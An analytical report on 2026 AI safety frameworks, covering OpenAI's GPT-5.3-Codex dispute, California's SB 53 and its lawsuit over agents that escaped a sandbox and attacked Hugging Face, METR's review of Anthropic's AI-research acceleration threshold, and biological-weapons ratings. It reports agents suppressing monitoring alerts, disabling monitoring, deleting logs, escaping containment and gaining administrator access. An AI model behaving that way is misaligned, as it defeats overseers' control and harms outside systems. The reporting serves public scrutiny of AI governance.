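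Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI made such an argument when it said the model lacked the autonomy to be dangerous.

Apollo's results do not show that the argument was wrong, because Apollo told the model to commit sabotage, used short tasks, and did not test whether the model could hide its work from realistic monitoring. Apollo also found that the model rarely acted deceptively, and OpenAI read its own monitoring as a sign that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. Both findings give reason to think the practical risk was low, but the framework did not make the safeguards conditional on a model's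 behaviour.

### Did the July attack undercut OpenAI's defence?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face five months later kept working for more than two days without human direction. They were copies of later models, so the attack is only weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong in February about GPT-5.3-Codex's capacity for long-range autonomy.

The attack counts more against OpenAI's method. In February, the company made a safeguard depend on an ability it had no good way to measure. In July, monitoring lapsed because OpenAI had underestimated the research model, which shows how such a rule can fail. Requiring the safeguard for every model rated High in cybersecurity would at least have removed one of the estimates.

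The attack also matters under OpenAI's narrower reading of the rule. OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity, so if Sol also had long-range autonomy, OpenAI should have had safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. The same would apply to the research model if it belonged at High or above, which seems likely given its part in the attack.

OpenAI could argue that a test is not an internal deployment, or that too few of its staff used the research model for the use to count as large-scale. Tens of thousands of agents is a large scale by most standards, but the framework may be referring to everyday work by employees. OpenAI does not appear to have published an autonomy assessment for either model.

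In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This problem is closer to the one the disputed clause was meant to prevent, and it supports the case for requiring protections early. Like the July attack, however, it is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex itself was dangerous.

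### What California's SB 53 requires

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken both its own policy and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can choose most of its content and change it later, but must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. Johnston told Nolan that this was a minimal requirement to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

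The law also forbids misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI has a better defence against this charge than against the charge of not following the framework, because its system card disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring. But disclosing the interpretation doesn't make it correct, and OpenAI presented it as explaining the existing rule, not changing it.

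Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Nolan reported that OpenAI might face fines in the millions, which would take several violations. Even that would be a small sum for OpenAI, and a public finding that it had broken its safety commitments would probably hurt it more.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

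A similar allegation might be harder to make now that OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for meeting its legal requirements. Anyone accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53 would first have to show that the law covers the document containing the broken promise.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack because it did not injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to the state, not the public, so outsiders might not learn of even a reportable incident.

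This is a serious gap for anyone trying to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a break-in that does little damage can still be strong evidence of what a model can do. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, but other companies may have had failures they didn't disclose.

A law that holds companies to their own promises can also encourage them to promise less. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause near certain red lines. This doesn't show that SB 53 was the reason, since competition would be enough to explain it. But the law lets a company replace a precise commitment with a vague one, as long as it publishes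 the change.

The European Union's AI Act relies less on what companies choose to promise. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that markets a model must manage its risks throughout its life, which can include its development. The research model that attacked Hugging Face would probably fall outside the Act because OpenAI never intended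 to release it. SB 53 covers more internal use, because it requires a developer's framework to address the catastrophic risks that such use creates.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, about two months after his office said it was investigating the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two areas of state law.

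One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it kept running experiments despite evidence that its protections were too weak.

The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop the conduct or remove the danger. California argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices, according to Boone.

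The state's main argument does not require proof that a model crossed a threshold. The Attorney General's Office says OpenAI's models can find new flaws in computer networks and attack them autonomously, which resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, but it cites these abilities to argue that OpenAI knew it was testing something dangerous. If OpenAI set up the test environment carelessly, that would be true whether the models belonged at High or Critical. At a press conference, Bonta described the duty as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

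In the introduction to its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but doesn't specify there which ones. To prove this, the state would have to identify a policy, show what it required in July and show what OpenAI did instead. A High or Critical rating could matter if the policy's requirements depended on it.

The claim about misleading statements could give safety frameworks legal weight even where SB 53 does not apply. If a company tells customers it follows safeguards that it doesn't follow, the statement may be deceptive even if it was voluntary. The state would still have to convince a court that OpenAI's promises were specific enough to be false. OpenAI might respond as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by arguing that its critics misunderstood what it promised.

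### What California alleges and what other evidence supports

The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning it believes they are true but has not yet proved them. Public evidence supports some of the allegations.

| California's allegation | Other public evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped | An internal software service that agents were misusing failed on July 4. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day but did not link its models to the Hugging Face attack until July 20. This supports "missed" better than "ignored" |
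| OpenAI tested the models without proper oversight | OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company was not monitoring the research model |
| OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face | OpenAI's published timeline instead says that a security alert on July 19 led to the discovery |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI has reported this itself |
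| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | No court or regulator has publicly found this |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | OpenAI knew that its models could exploit mistakes in test environments, but whether it should have expected an attack on another company is disputed |

The February system card could help California argue that the attack was foreseeable. GPT-5.3-Codex had twice exploited a logging service OpenAI accidentally left exposed in its tests, once to delete alerts and once to recover a password it was supposed to get another way. The card was published five months before agents used a flaw in OpenAI's internal software to get onto the internet. In those tests, however, the model was attacking a simulated network as instructed, and there was no sign that it had reached anyone else's systems. The results gave OpenAI a reason to check its test environments for unintended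 routes, but did not show that a model would use one to attack an outside company.

OpenAI's framework calls for testing models without safeguards, which weakens the allegation that the company "deliberately omits or removes" them during testing. California's stronger argument is that a company testing an unrestricted model needs correspondingly better isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI could also argue that there is no longer a nuisance for a court to stop, since it has shut down the research model and tightened its controls. The state argues that the danger continues, citing other incidents that include unauthorised access to a foreign government's health database. The agent's escape from OpenAI's training environment on September 20, after the company had strengthened its protections, may also help the state's case.

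### What the investigators obtained

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state may therefore have seen far more than outside experts had.

The Attorney General's Office says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties that described selected incidents in general terms. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details about all the incidents it knew of. If this account is accurate, researchers at METR and Redwood, who had no legal powers, saw much better evidence about the attack than the state's lawyers did, because they worked from the agents' own transcripts and messages.

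The complaint's most significant new allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

Without a definition of losing control, the number is hard to interpret. It could include anything from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to one that broke into another company. It suggests that OpenAI's containment failed repeatedly, but it is poor evidence that 80 incidents were as serious as the July attack, or that any particular model had crossed a threshold. A list of the incidents, with the model involved in each, would be very useful to outside experts.

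### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, whereas the state claims the company was stonewalling.

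Other companies face similar problems. On November 12, four nonprofit groups filed a separate suit under the same unfair competition law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But a company can still handle a common problem carelessly, and Pusateri's statement does not address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances about monitoring were accurate.

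California's case is still at an early stage. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, and a Reuters report published the next day in The Jerusalem Post, *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, mentions no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI. If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to seek internal documents and sworn testimony with a court's help. These could include any assessment OpenAI made of the research model before the attack, which would show whether the company had considered the model's hacking ability or autonomy.

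## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

A model that speeds up AI research leaves nothing as visible as the logs, stolen files and victim that the attack on Hugging Face left behind. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for this ability, a company must estimate how fast its models are improving and how fast they would have improved without AI's help. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. In February, it had concluded, mainly from a survey of sixteen employees, that its newest model was below a much lower threshold.

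### Why companies fear automated AI research

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new models at Anthropic. If this continues far enough, a model could design and develop its own successor without human help. The Anthropic Institute calls this recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself*, and says that it has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

Progress could outrun a company's ability to test for new dangers well before that point. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a more capable model adds to the company's total research effort, which then produces a still more capable model. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even if the company gets no more chips; otherwise, the acceleration fades. Limited computing power is likely to weaken the loop, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and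 someone who has ideas ten times faster still has to wait for the results.

Anthropic's policy covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, the company evaluates models only on AI research, because they are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess.

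Anthropic also worries that once models do much of the research, they may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and that a deceptive model could tamper with that analysis. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had already used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, although it thought this posed little risk at the time.

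### The wording of the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One applies if the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at up to five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which came into dispute in 2026.

For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI. The doubling must also plausibly be "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" and not to factors such as more staff or chips. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even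 greater acceleration.

The condition uses the words "expect" and "plausible", so it can be met without a measured doubling or proof that AI caused one.

Until February 2026, the policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It reached the upper one if it dramatically accelerated the company's progress. Version 3.0, published on February 24, replaced both with a single threshold. The company concedes in version 3.4 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties, but that version contains none.

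### The commitment to pause

Version 3.0 changed the consequences of crossing a threshold even more than it changed the threshold itself. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not keep risk acceptable. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

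Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to follow its recommendations for the industry only in some situations where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. Its promise to pause therefore now depends largely on what those competitors do.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In its defense, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. But people influenced by the promise when deciding to work for or support the company still had reason to expect it to hold when it became inconvenient. Anthropic dropped the unconditional version in the same month that it found its tests could no longer show that a new model was below the lower AI research threshold. The timing does not prove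 a connection, since Anthropic had a general argument about competition, but it meant the old commitment was never put to a hard test on AI research.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 under the older policy, so it had to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The model scored close to the maximum on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic wrote in the system card that the tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling this out. Anthropic said it based its decision mainly on a staff survey.

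Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Some had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported the final result as zero out of sixteen.

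Asking about contradictory answers was reasonable, but Anthropic does not report going back to the eleven who had said no. Some of them might also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. Correcting mistakes only among the people who said yes can lower the number of yeses but cannot raise it.

The sample was also small. Even if the sixteen had been chosen at random and had all genuinely said no, about one in six of Anthropic's technical staff could still have disagreed with them. They weren't chosen at random, since Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, whereas for earlier models it had surveyed only power users. The broader group may have been more representative, but people who use a model less intensively are less likely to know how much it can do.

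Insiders' opinions are useful because they know the work best, but they were estimating the effect of improvements nobody had made yet, for an employer with a model to release. In another Claude system card, power users said the model made them about twice as productive by the median estimate and more than three times as productive by the mean. Sceptics in a LessWrong discussion started by the user wunan suspected that these figures were inflated, citing a METR study that had found people overestimating how much AI helped them. Such unreliability would also make self-reports weak grounds for ruling out a large effect.

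Anthropic argued more broadly in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

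METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By May, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. So Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but it hadn't shown this in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that readers could not see.

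METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had focused on full automation in its argument and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced the researchers. The evidence from later in the year was about this kind of speedup.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was a large jump over the company's earlier models. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. Anthropic's unreleased models suggested that the faster pace had continued, which made it much harder to defend the view that Mythos was a single leap in an otherwise steady trend. Someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

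In the public version of another risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

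METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This correction is fair because, although Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, readers could reasonably have thought that the company was comfortably below the threshold, while Anthropic treated that question as open in its private report.

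METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The policy also counts expected progress, so Anthropic, with an indicator at 1.97 and better models on the way, had a reason to consider the threshold met in August. Anthropic could reply that this was only one indicator and that it expected the true figure to be lower.

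Anthropic continued to publish estimates that autumn. Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a smaller Haiku model. These figures look lower than the private August estimate, but companies and evaluators use different models and methods, so small differences between their estimates mean little.

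### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examine Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark results, staffing records, and data on computing power and AI use. Anthropic also gave them measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

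METR studied the company's records of what its unreleased models could do. It did not test the models, because it neither requested nor received access to them. The records included the date each model became available to most employees. These dates mattered because a model can speed up research inside the company for months before the public hears of it, and some models never go on sale.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected and kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR took no payment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

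METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it does not seem to have been seeking a dramatic result. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later ones solve nearly all of them. The index can place models from different years on one scale because it combines easy and hard benchmarks.

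METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, or nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

| METR's calculation | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
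| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence METR saw | About 2 times |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's decisions about which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark results alone can't show whether the pace of progress has doubled or barely increased.

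METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older results may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers did, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of earlier progress. If Anthropic's pace varied between March 2024 and October 2025, twice its average pace would be less than twice its pace in the fastest period.

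Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies only to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. A model may get much better at these without improving as much at deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic's models were also close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks.

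### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. Other factors probably had a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the explanation.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

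Davidson adds that part of the recent progress may have come from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. If so, the same amount of research would have produced better models even without more help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration was below 50%. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as an explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about research compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. If AI helps them come up with more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Some of the resulting progress then comes from the extra compute.

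Greenblatt's model of research, which Tadepalli uses, suggests how large this effect could be. It assumes that the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so if labour and research compute increase by the same factor, labour accounts for about 55% of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's figure of 80% would attribute about 44% to AI's labour.

Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, though it depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic remained below its threshold, because the policy requires only that a doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, and most people would consider a 44% contribution substantial.

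METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Anthropic was therefore much closer to meeting its threshold through AI speeding up research than through AI replacing its staff.

### Twice the productivity is not twice the progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work, and the average was about twelve times. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not contradict METR's estimate that progress had only doubled.

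Greenblatt's formula helps explain why. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive, while computing power grows as before.

Because the researchers have no additional computing power for experiments, doubling labour makes algorithms improve only about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Over the year, they become about five times as efficient (3^1.46 ≈ 5). Training compute still triples, so effective scale grows about fifteenfold (3 × 5).

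Twice the normal rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth. Fifteenfold growth means progress is only about 23% faster than normal, since 9^1.23 is about 15. Anthropic would be far below its threshold even though its researchers had become twice as productive.

If training compute still triples, 81-fold growth in a year would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient. Their efficiency normally triples each year, so this would be three years of progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Under the same formula, researchers would have to get about 7.4 times as much done.

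In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reached a similar range of four to nine times with slightly different assumptions. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to maintain the new pace. The staff polls happen to match this figure well, but she acknowledged that the true number could be much higher or lower.

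Because these quantities differ, people can easily exaggerate or understate the acceleration by choosing a convenient measure. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes the related point that producing much more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor, because other parts of the work can slow it down.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators write that the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were free to state their main conclusions and to say where the missing evidence mattered.

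According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the current acceleration. Outsiders can therefore examine much of the benchmark analysis but have little basis for checking the 80% figure.

The same problem affects METR's view of what comes next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most worrying findings, since the threshold depends partly on whether the trend is likely to continue, but it is also among the hardest for outsiders to assess.

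Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interests. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement much more than would be ideal, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

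A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter dated December 4. White said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The letter does not address whether the committee could have read the evidence in confidence, which would have been much less likely to help competitors than publication.

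### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before such a sale, is dated October 26. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its S-1 in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

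On November 6, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Four days later, Anthropic amended its S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed in its current models.

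Anthropic and Cotra therefore agreed that the threshold had been met, but not necessarily that progress had already doubled. Anthropic said its expectations satisfied the condition as written, so it was not declaring the threshold met only as a precaution.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the stronger claim that the company had already observed a doubling. METR's central estimate was about two, but plausible methods gave much lower figures, and its comparison did not isolate Anthropic's fastest earlier period. But Anthropic is already moving perhaps 1.9 times as fast, and its next models may help even more, so it has good reason to expect to reach two.

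The announcement carries some weight because it appeared in a securities filing, and companies can face legal claims if they mislead investors. But it still isn't neutral, since some investors may see faster research as a risk and others as a reason to buy shares.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. This uncertainty is a good reason to count expected progress, because a company that waited until it could measure a doubling precisely might learn of it only after its models had become much more capable.

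### What Anthropic owed after crossing the threshold

Anthropic's policy lists several things the company will do at this threshold. A pause is not among them.

- Complete ambitious research projects on security, aimed at protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution.
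- Examine Claude's behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings and by testing whether its auditing methods can catch problems.
- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.
- Publish risk reports on its progress with these measures, with review by at least one expert and disinterested outside party.

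Outsiders can easily check only the last of these measures. METR had already reviewed the AI research section of the August report, so Anthropic had begun outside review before it declared the threshold met. But that report is not evidence of what the company did after November 10. In early December, less than four weeks later, the public record did not establish whether Anthropic had completed the other measures.

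A breach might be difficult to show even later. The list summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and from Anthropic's safety roadmaps, and the company describes the goals in those roadmaps as "not hard commitments". It is also unclear when several of the measures would count as complete. For example, Anthropic could fund an ambitious security project and publish its results while remaining vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

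METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. The check would have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up with the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped it midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own plans. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even groups backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should also guard against its own most privileged staff, including the chief executive, and show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Falling short of these standards would not necessarily break Anthropic's policy.

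In the letter, White points instead to a wider effort to slow the industry down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and in early December proposed that legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. White said Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards Amodei's proposals. A legal limit would also bind competitors, which addresses Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. Until such a limit exists, Anthropic can continue developing models after crossing this threshold without breaking its listed plans for that threshold.

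## Biological weapons: thresholds treated as crossed before anyone could prove it

Companies have to rely on proxies to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a direct test would mean having people build one. By contrast, Anthropic had years of its own records for judging how fast its research was moving, and AISI could build a network for Astra to attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), testing is often prohibited, and much of the evidence about who might attempt an attack, and where they would get stuck, is confidential. Even after a real attack, investigators might not be able to tell how much the model had helped.

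In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to apply stronger protections to a model without having shown that it needed them.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In early 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need its stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, but warned that its next models might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Opus 4, released that May, was the first model to receive them. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required these protections.

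Anthropic called the decision proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the policy also required the stronger protections whenever the company had not determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so they were compulsory for Opus 4 if the company's testers could not establish that.

The protections were also quite narrow. Classifiers blocked requests for extended help with making a weapon, but Anthropic did not try to block single facts people could easily find elsewhere. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One of these limited how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if it found the model was below the threshold.

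OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons, though its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible." In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High with the same caveat about evidence.

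OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together put a model over it.

The test results did not point clearly either way.

| Type of test | ChatGPT agent's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | None reported |
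| Virology troubleshooting with images (350 questions) | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models | 40% on average |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (108 questions) | Below the experts, but the best of the models tested | 42% for the median expert |
| Hands-on know-how and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Better than most PhD experts, but below their consensus | 63% at the experts' 80th percentile, 80% for their consensus |

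The model's clearest improvement was in finding and combining scattered information. SecureBio, an organisation that builds biosecurity tests, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison favours the newer model somewhat, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

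OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version that rarely refused. They thought it would help graduate students and experienced researchers most. An undergraduate would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings are evidence against a High rating, which is about novices, though the experts also worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

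OpenAI was right not to wait for better evidence, but its account is weaker because the same reasoning applied almost as well to o3, which it had released in April without a High rating.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI rated their models in 2026

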